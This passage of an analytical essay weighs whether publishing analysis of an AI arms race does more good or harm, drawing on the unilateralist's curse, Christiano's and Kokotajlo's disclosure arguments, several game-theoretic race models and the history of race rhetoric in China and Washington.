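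The argument also assumes that inspections could work. A commenter pointed out that governments might be able to develop AI in secret with a few programmers in a few rooms, and those who replied accepted that compliance would be much harder to verify than with nuclear weapons. In the chapter from *Singularity Rising*, the president rejects mutual monitoring because each side would show the other a fake programme. Tomasik quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. If inspection is impossible, telling governments what is at stake gives them a reason to race without a way to stop. By 2023, however, companies were spending billions of dollars to scale up their models, which is much harder to hide than a few programmers.

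Tomasik also thought that governments would be more likely to negotiate if they considered the problem decades in advance. They would see that talks had time to succeed before anyone lost much ground, so they would be less likely to panic. In 2013 most AI research seemed to be public, so a country gave up little by waiting. He and his friend agreed that publicity would make governments react earlier but disagreed about how. His argument was good when he made it, but it gets weaker as the technology approaches, because a warning published only a few years ahead doesn't leave decades for talks.

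His observation that analysts of other arms races rarely worry about discussing them in public is the weakest of the five, as he partly recognised. Analysts who think public discussion is dangerous tend to keep quiet, so the public hears mainly from analysts who disagree. Analysts of the nuclear race were also mostly writing about weapons that governments already had, so they could not have started that race. Security scholars now discuss an AI race openly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on competition between the United States and China. Such work is evidence of what is normal among people who publish, but not of whether open discussion is safe.

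The last reason was persuasion. A specific account of an arms race shows why countries need to cooperate, whereas a general appeal for harmony is easy to ignore. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this idea more rigorously. The United States might race for artificial superintelligence if it assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. The paper argues that the same assumptions imply that a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy.

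They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it would rather hold back if its rival does too, but would race if it expected the rival to race. The numbers below illustrate this, and higher numbers are better for the country that is choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
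|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so a country should hold back if

4q > 1 + 2q, that is, if q > 1/2

An essay would prevent a race if it raised each government's confidence in the other from 40% to 60%, and start one if it lowered that confidence from 60% to 40%. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither change would matter, because both countries would race anyway. So if Katzke and Futerman are right, strategic analysis can do a lot of good or harm, depending on what it leads each government to expect of the other.

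They also describe what a rational government should conclude, but a real one may conclude something else. Readers can accept that advanced AI would be decisive without following the argument any further. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours cooperation and deterrence, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example of the position it opposes. He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world will be at stake in the race. The premise persuades people, as Tomasik hoped, but an author who uses it to argue for a treaty can't stop others from citing it as a reason to race.

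Tomasik was not sure that a race between governments would be the worst outcome. He thought it could easily be better than a contest among a dozen private developers, where compromise might be impossible. Two governments could at least make a treaty and impose a moratorium on companies. Some readers disagreed. One suggested that governments might overlook AI until it was too late, and that people should encourage them to do so. Another thought governments had frightening goals of their own. The friend could therefore have been right that publicity would bring governments in sooner but wrong that this would be harmful. This much uncertainty also makes the curse stronger.

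### Two private conversations

One reader asked Tomasik whether he had really just publicly posted an idea he was not sure people should discuss in public. Another replied that a forum post was hardly a campaign to publicise the idea in government circles.

Tomasik also replied that before posting he had held two private conversations about "whether I should make this post," and that the general consensus favoured sharing the essay on LessWrong. He thought the benefit of discussing the topic "among ourselves" exceeded the possible harm. He considered making it widely known to governments a separate decision, and wanted a careful consensus before anyone did so.

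This partly follows the principle of conformity. Tomasik knew that he might be the optimist, and he asked other people while he could still change his mind. But two conversations provide only a limited correction. If each was with one person and the three of them decided by majority, then at V = −1 they would approve a harmful post 7% of the time with independent errors, compared with 16% for him alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure would be about 12%. The 12% figure is probably closer, because people tend to hold such conversations with those who share their outlook. He does not say whom he asked, whether the worried friend was one of them, or what he would have done if they had said no.

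His distinction between audiences is harder to defend. Anyone can read LessWrong, including a government analyst. The Foundational Research Institute, the research group where he worked, later posted the essay on its website. The revised version mentions no wider consultation. If officials did not read the essay, it was probably because they had no reason to look for it, not because he had kept it from them.

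He could also have counted the people who had already published something about AI races. Chalmers had, as had Armstrong and colleagues, and *Singularity Rising* also discussed the subject. But as with the arms-race analysts, this count would have missed anyone who had decided not to publish. A larger private survey, like the one Cotra later ran before a funding decision, might have found some of them.

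### The strict view

Some people in AI safety would have wanted Tomasik to publish much less. In one forum debate, a commenter argued that public research on AI strategy probably does more harm than good, because good research will contain hazardous information and bad research will create confusion.

There is a serious case for withholding analysis of an AI arms race from publication. Writers have to predict how governments will respond, and they usually can't question the officials concerned or test the prediction on a small scale. A government that starts a programme because of an essay won't close the programme if the writer retracts the essay. The people who could use good analysis are often few enough to receive it privately. Bad analysis can do harm even when nobody acts on it, because officials who have heard several weak arguments about AI may be less willing to listen to a strong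 one.

Supporters of the strict view accept that private work can lead to useful public results, and some propose that several partly independent teams exchange drafts and publish only what survives that review. They also want anyone who thinks a topic is safe to talk with people who think it is dangerous before publishing an essay arguing that everyone else is too cautious. By that standard, how many private conversations Tomasik had matters less than whether they were with people who shared his friend's fears.

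The claim that good strategy work is always hazardous goes too far, because it assumes that whatever helps the author's side must also help a rival do harm. This may be true of a plan for winning a race, but a plan for verifying a treaty is useless unless both sides have it. Critics of the strict view also cite Bostrom and colleagues' work on the unilateralist's curse, which is public strategy research with no obvious use to an attacker. Defenders reply that such papers come out of private discussion rather than public debate. That may be right, but it is an argument against drafting in public and gives no reason to withhold the finished paper.

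Private discussion also has the weakness of any vote within a small field, since people who exchange drafts for years may come to share the same mistakes. Some participants in these debates knew of private discussions they had no part in, and wanted to start a separate public one for this reason. The strict view is much more convincing for analysis that would help one side get ahead than for analysis of how all sides could stop.

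### Christiano's argument for sharing capability findings

By 2023 the debate had shifted from whether a race might happen to how much people should reveal about existing AI systems. Paul Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests whether AI models can do dangerous things. He focused on language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He wanted the team to share its tests, the results and detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. He was also willing to share small design improvements when the results were hard to separate from how an agent worked.

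He accepted that this might attract investment and speed up AI development. But his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5–10 times as large as the harms of acceleration.

Christiano thought most of the benefit comes from people not being taken by surprise. A company that underestimates its own system will spend too little on protecting it from theft. It may also trust a test's results because it wrongly believes the system can't tell that it is being tested. Governments are more likely to act when they have clear evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

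He had several reasons for thinking publishing does less harm than people fear. The people most eager to build powerful AI are already working on it as fast as they can and know what the models can do, so published findings mainly inform everyone else. He thought recent progress had come mostly from larger models and greater efficiency, which did not depend on a detailed understanding of the models' strengths and weaknesses. Useful techniques also tend to occur to many people at once. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, several people had independently thought of having it reason step by step.

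His least obvious argument is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. For language-model agents, he guessed that speeding up AI by one day today would give back half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also thought that a later day was worth more, since people learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and governments pay more attention. If r is the number of days regained and m is how many times more valuable a later day is, then the net gain, measured in present days, is

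r × m − 1

| Days regained later (r) | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano guessed that a later day was about twice as valuable for technical safety work, which puts his central estimate at break-even. He expected the multiple to be higher for policy. The result is very sensitive to r, which nobody has measured. He also pointed out that the average across all forms of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day produces no net gain. He still thought acceleration was probably harmful overall, but much less harmful than its critics assumed.

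One can roughly compare his guess with the corrected threshold from the case for restraint. The comparison uses the middle of his range, a ratio of about 7, and treats the logarithm of the ratio as the value he is estimating, with break-even as the starting point. If people typically misjudge such ratios by a factor of three, his estimate is about 1.8 standard deviations above break-even, well above the threshold of 1.13 for five agents. If they typically misjudge them by a factor of ten, it is only about 0.85 above, which is enough for a group of two but not for a group of five. A factor of ten is not an absurd error for a wild guess, so his conclusion depends partly on how many other people agree with him.

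Christiano writes that small groups should not act alone against the consensus about a risk. But he believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing, and that possibly even most effective altruists did, though he expected them to be among the most sceptical. This is an imagined vote of the kind that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Christiano usefully adds that he would become more sceptical if he learned of majority opposition "in some relevant community," though he does not promise to follow the majority. His guess about opinion was reasonable, since Cotra's survey that year found strong support for a closely related project.

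He also argued that keeping quiet was not a safe default, because limiting public understanding could itself lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes silence carries no risk, but withholding information is still easier to reverse than publishing it. ARC Evals could always release more later, and at first it published an account of its tests of two leading models without the transcripts or the details of the agents.

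### Whether companies should build AGI in secret

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over what AI companies should disclose about systems they have built but not released. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that there was a good chance someone would train AGI before the end of the decade. That would leave little of the time that Tomasik's case for early negotiation depended on. Kokotajlo argued that if a company trained AGI in secret, a few executives and officials would make the most important decisions, and very few people would be able to notice their mistakes.

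Kokotajlo once thought that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to expect them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to learn most of what mattered by spying, even if the American public didn't know it. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did. On this view, a company that publishes its reasons for thinking a system is safe tells foreign rivals little that would help them.

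A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret* replied that this overlooked domestic rivals. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from a public announcement. If a company released its internal measurements, gave outsiders access to its models and let its staff talk, competitors could see which research was working. They could use that information to raise money, and could also train cheaper models on the better model's outputs.

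The reply was that this explains why no company would want to disclose such things alone, but that the proposal should be judged as a rule for all of them. Investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, but without credible sources the public can dismiss it as hype. The commenter was sympathetic but added that sharing might speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making secret discoveries less profitable. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but careful companies may also guard their secrets best, in which case a disclosure rule would hurt them the most.

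A common rule would end the unilateralist situation, because no company would be deciding alone. It would not settle whether disclosure is good, and a government could impose a harmful rule on everyone at once. But it would remove the advantage that a secretive company now has over an open one, and let people debate the rule before anyone revealed anything. Openness also has some theoretical support. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which rival firms need both trust and some transparency about each other's work to agree on a slowdown.

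### Four claims about a race

People in these disputes often argued about different kinds of information. Someone who writes about an AI race might reveal that a race is possible, that the prize is large, how close the rivals are, or how to build the technology. The unilateralist's curse is a strong reason to withhold some of these kinds of information and a weak reason to withhold others.

By the time Tomasik wrote, the unilateralist's curse gave little reason to withhold the claim that a race is possible. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong had discussed arms control for advanced AI in 2009, and the people at West Point had come up with the idea of a race in conversation. The correction for the curse assumes that everyone else has kept quiet, so it no longer applies once the idea is public. An author should still ask whether drawing more attention to the idea would do good, but he can rely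 on his own judgement, as he would for any other essay.

The general claim that the prize is large was equally public, and it is the claim most likely to make a government want to race. It is also hard to withhold, since anyone who explains why advanced AI is dangerous has to explain how powerful it would be. The unilateralist's curse matters more for new and credible evidence, such as a demonstration that a system can do something of military value. Only a few people can provide such evidence, and any one of them can make it public. Christiano's findings were partly of this kind, so he needed to argue that the warning was worth the acceleration.

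Estimates of how close rivals are raise a different problem. They go out of date, so each new one can reveal something new even if the previous one was public. Several insiders may have the figures, any of them can release them, and a government that has responded can't easily go back. In the trust dilemma, a report that a rival is racing lowers q directly. These conditions favor the curse if such reports do more harm than good, which race models can help assess. A false report that a rival is close could also start a race as effectively as a true one. Tomasik said little about such estimates. He named a race between the United States and China as a possibility, and his remark that countries lost little by waiting was, if anything, reassuring.

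The curse gives the most reason for restraint with technical detail, such as instructions for building the technology. Even some people who write freely about a race accept this. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner urged AI companies to guard their algorithmic secrets, which he compared to blueprints. He complained that a spy could pick them up at a San Francisco party or by looking through office windows, and he expected key breakthroughs to reach China within 12 to 24 months. Many employees could release these secrets, but their silence is weak evidence that release would be harmful, since they may be protecting their jobs or their employer's profits. The case for restraint therefore depends more on how many of them could talk, and on the fact that nobody can take back a method once it is released.

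The 2025 dispute is hard to resolve because a single disclosure can contain more than one of these claims. Kokotajlo wanted companies to reveal how capable their systems were, which would show the public how close AGI was. His critic worried that the same measurements would show competitors which methods worked. A company could publish a test result without saying how it had trained the model, but a competitor would still learn that the result was possible.

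## Whether knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

A company or government that learns its rivals are just behind may skip safety tests to stay ahead, while one that learns they are years behind can take its time. Anyone deciding whether to publish an estimate of how close rivals are needs to know which reaction is likely to matter more. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of technology races in which taking more care over safety slows development.

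### When the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

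A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival succeeding safely. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds a safe AI, while a team with enmity 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the laggard can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it could expect slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking isn't worth it if

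s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, if s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the gap between the teams divided by their enmity, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe, while two teams that knew they were level would take no precautions.

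Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. They assume capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. The equilibrium safety levels for two teams are as follows.

| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(2e) |
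| Only its own capability, x | x/(1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e for the leader |

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Their formulas support only part of this claim.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Disaster if teams know nothing | If they know only their own capability | If they know both |
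|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. But once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5, it does so whenever µ is below about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper but leave it out of the abstract and conclusion.

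The difference arises because each kind of knowledge leads different teams to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, so the worst case is a race between two weak teams. If both capabilities are public, the worst case is a race between two closely matched teams, even if both are strong. When µ is large, two teams are much more likely to be closely matched than to both be weak.

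Complete ignorance is now mostly a theoretical case. Armstrong and colleagues thought it resembled AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies that build and test large models know far more about their own capabilities, so the practical question is whether they should also know their rivals' capabilities.

### When luck can decide the race

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep two competitors, which they treat as states, but let the one with the lower score win by luck. If a state leads by k after both have chosen their safety levels, its chance of winning is

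1/(1 + exp(−mk))

Here m is decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. The 2013 model is the case where m is infinite.

Consider two states that know they are level and both choose safety s. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. Winning is worth s × e more than letting the other win, so the expected gain is mεse/4. The cost is ε/2, because the state had a 50% chance of winning anyway and would now win with less safety. These balance when

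s = 2/(me)

At enmity 0.9, evenly matched states therefore take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. At m = 5, their safety level is 0.44, whereas in the 2013 model it would be zero.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for different gaps when both states know the gap and enmity is 0.9.

| Capability gap | Decisiveness of 5 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
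| 0.5 | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes a race between close rivals much safer, because neither gains much by taking fewer precautions, but it makes a very uneven race slightly more dangerous. With a gap of 1 and a decisiveness of 5, the leader takes full precautions, but the laggard has a safety level of only about 0.34 and wins 16% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. They explain that states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may sharply reduce safety to win. As decisiveness falls, close rivals soon stop finding it worthwhile to cut corners. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly, so private information becomes more dangerous. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9,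 this happens when decisiveness (m) falls below 6.

However, public information isn't always worse when decisiveness is high. With the same µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a 49.5% chance of disaster whether information is private or public. With a smaller µ, private information would be worse, even though the higher score always won.

Nobody has measured m for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low for a new technology and higher when developers are improving an existing one. If they are right, a contest to scale up existing AI models is probably more decisive than AI research was in 2013, which weakens the case for publicising how close the competitors are. In a forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

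They also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing state may run dangerous tests before the race ends. When they let the loser's safety level count too, the race becomes more dangerous for two reasons. Losers tend to be less careful, and each state has less reason to be safe when part of the benefit depends on the other's behaviour. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows anyone's capability, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, each state chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, unless it was already at the maximum.

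Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case is their main evidence that secrecy can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages," and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four.

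But by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Knowing that its rival was weak evidently didn't stop the build-up, although the model would lead one to expect it to. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how carefully it develops them. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common.

### Learning whether a rival has stopped

Competitors in these models choose a safety level once, but real competitors can see what a rival does and respond, so information can also help them cooperate. If two companies want to slow down together, each needs to know whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

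In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a selfish firm that is ahead will wait for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

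But better information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that advance until they stop for good, where each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on the other to follow in time.

Each firm may also fear that its rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop. In one numerical example, each thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement fails because each prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse, while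 a large one could make them better.

Experimental evidence is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game with at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

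They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though the evidence for this depended on how they analysed the data.

This somewhat supports the idea that a leader relaxes when it knows it is ahead. It also suggests that laggards may take more risks when they learn they are behind. But the researchers didn't vary what players knew about each other, and each player risked only his own winnings. People might be more careful if they were risking a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

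### Secrecy about achievements and about methods

A company can announce what its system can do without publishing how it built the system. Rivals then learn more about the gap between them and the company, but they don't get a method they could use to close it.

In the 2013 model, suppose the gap is 0.4, enmity is 0.5 and both teams know this. The leader's safety level is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the laggard obtains a method that halves the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes a similar argument against spying, and adds that spies probably increase enmity as well as reducing the leader's lead. If enmity also rose to 0.6, the chance of disaster would be 67%.

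Keeping methods secret therefore looks safer than keeping achievements secret. Aschenbrenner relies on a similar point in *Situational Awareness*, where he calls a healthy lead a "necessary buffer." But a lead only lets a company be careful if the company knows it has one. If every company hides its achievements too, the leader may assume that a rival is close behind and cut corners unnecessarily.

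Sharing methods can also build trust. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies as one way to reduce enmity. In their model, the leader's safety depends only on the ratio of the gap to enmity, so if sharing halves both, the leader is as safe as before. Sharing with an ally who becomes friendlier as a result could be worthwhile, while theft by a rival would probably reduce the gap and increase enmity.

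Companies would find it difficult to reveal their achievements without also revealing their methods. A company that says its system is far ahead may be bluffing, as Khrushchev was, and outsiders may need to see much of the system to check. Test results can also give away which methods work, as Kokotajlo's critic warned. An independent inspector could examine the systems privately and publish only a comparison of the companies' progress, but every company would have to trust the inspector.

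### Learning that there is a race

Tomasik's friend feared that an essay would persuade governments to start racing, which is different from telling governments already in a race how strong their rivals are. Neither the 2013 model nor the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues covers the decision to join a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model and point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

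The atomic bomb shows why the decision to enter a race matters. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Ellsberg explained Szilard's support for the Manhattan Project by his belief that the Allies were racing Hitler. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail. In either race model, the United States could have responded to learning that Germany was far behind by being more careful, but not by deciding against building a bomb.

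Adding a competitor can also matter more than changing what competitors know about each other. A lone team in the 2013 model has no rival to beat, so it takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, adding a second team raises the chance to 42% if capabilities are public, and adding a third raises it to 53%. If the two teams' capabilities were private, the chance would be 56%, only 14 points higher than if they were public. The zero is too optimistic, because real developers working alone can still make mistakes. Still, an essay that brings in a new competitor could do more harm than one that tells existing competitors about each other.

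An essay that convinced governments already in a race that the prize was larger might make disaster more likely. In the models, a government that would lose more by coming second has higher enmity, and with a gap of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of disaster from 60% to 78%. Whether the same essay would make a government start racing is a separate question.

Some recent models include competitors' reasons for racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the same model, dividing the industry's resources among more firms raises the risk, because the firms put more of those resources into speed.

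*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a situation closer to what the friend feared, in which two countries can each race or observe a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. The model also includes differences in capability and uncertainty about who will win.

Here is a simplified version with evenly matched countries. If both hold back, the winner succeeds safely and each country is equally likely to be the winner. If only one races, it wins for certain, but any winner that has raced avoids disaster only with probability s. The payoffs for the country that is choosing are then:

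| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 − W/2 | s(1 − W) |
| Race | s | s(1 − W/2) |

If q is again the probability that the rival holds back, a country should hold back if

q(1 − s − W/2) > (1 − q)sW/2

The next table gives the lowest q at which holding back is worthwhile.

| Winner's advantage (W) | If racing is 85% safe | If racing is 70% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 12% |
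| 0.2 | 63% | 26% |
| 0.4 | No level of trust is enough | 58% |

Suppose both governments start in the top left, with an advantage of 0.1 and racing 85% safe. If an essay convinces them only that the advantage is 0.2, the trust they need rises from 30% to 63%, which could start a race. If it also convinces them that racing is only 70% safe, they need 26%, slightly less than before. But if it convinces them that the advantage is 0.4, they need 58% even if they believe racing is only 70% safe. Tomasik and his friend could therefore both be right about how governments reason, but disagree because they expect readers to remember different parts of the argument.

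The essay could also change q, as in the trust dilemma. A fuller model would have to include that effect, how soon the governments would have had the idea anyway, and whether they could verify a treaty. It would also need more than two possible entrants, because a treaty between two governments would not hold back a third that had read the same essay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players, such as the United States and China, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also take part.

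## Whether public talk of an AI race has speeded it up

By 2025 the American government was openly promising to win an AI race, much as Tomasik's friend had feared twelve years earlier. But governments might have started talking this way even if nobody had written about AI arms races. AI systems improved greatly over those years, and companies and armed forces had their own reasons to want more spending on AI. To show that an essay sped up the race, one needs evidence that officials knew its argument and acted sooner because of it.

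### China's plan of 2017

China's State Council (2017) announced in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* that it wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. It aimed to catch up with American research by 2020 and to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 (Axios, 2017).

The best evidence about the plan's origins points to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. According to CNAS (2017), an American security think tank, two professors who advised the Chinese government and helped shape the plan told the *New York Times* that these matches had galvanised the country's politicians. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the effect to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

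AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, because China already had an industrial policy for AI. Its *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016, translated by CSET, was based on a 2015 campaign to spread internet technology through the economy. The 2017 plan also had commercial aims. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reports a target of more than 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) in annual output by 2025. Chinese planners may also have been reacting to a paper on AI that the Obama White House published nine months before the 2017 plan. They could have had any of these motives without reading about a race to build AGI, and the advisers who spoke to the press credited AlphaGo.

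### How race language reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, traces American fears of losing a race to China to that plan. She based much of it on a paper she wrote with other critics of race talk, so it makes a detailed case for one side. If she is right about the date, China's own announcement alarmed the United States more than any outsider's analysis did.

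Some of the early race talk was private. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. A norm against publishing analysis of AI races would not have prevented that conversation.

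Other companies made similar arguments in public. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when pressing for a larger military AI budget, and both won large contracts. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes Russian President Vladimir Putin's remark that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world," and warns that talk of an arms race adds to the risks of AI.

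People link earlier research on AI risk to policy more clearly than essays do. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to both that equipment and advanced chips. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work to a handful of people. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, before working at the commission.

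The date of the controls gives Tomasik's friend some support. The government imposed them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials were evidently worried about Chinese AI before the chatbot made the subject famous. But Matheny could have learned the relevant arguments from his colleagues even if they had published nothing.

After ChatGPT, officials took AGI more seriously. Many people in American policy circles came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage." Bostrom had analysed that kind of advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, long before officials adopted the idea. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also describes AGI as a subject that spread from the academic literature into policy. Carnegie Endowment (2023), however, traced much of the urgency to people extrapolating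 from recent AI systems, whose success had stunned even experts. These accounts are compatible, because officials used published theory to interpret ChatGPT and might have ignored the theory if ChatGPT had failed.

Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China." This shows that the officials feared China, but it doesn't establish what first caused that fear. It therefore doesn't settle whether public talk of a race mattered more than other causes.

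### From an essay to a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is the most plausible example of an essay that made a race more likely, because many people read it and it argued openly for winning. He published it in June 2024 and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He also argued that if the United States was far enough ahead, it could "cash in" part of its lead by spending time on making superintelligence safe, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

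Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this assumes too much. China would have to let the United States finish building superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose toll Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want a safety regime once it had won. Even then, its monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator take power in the United States.

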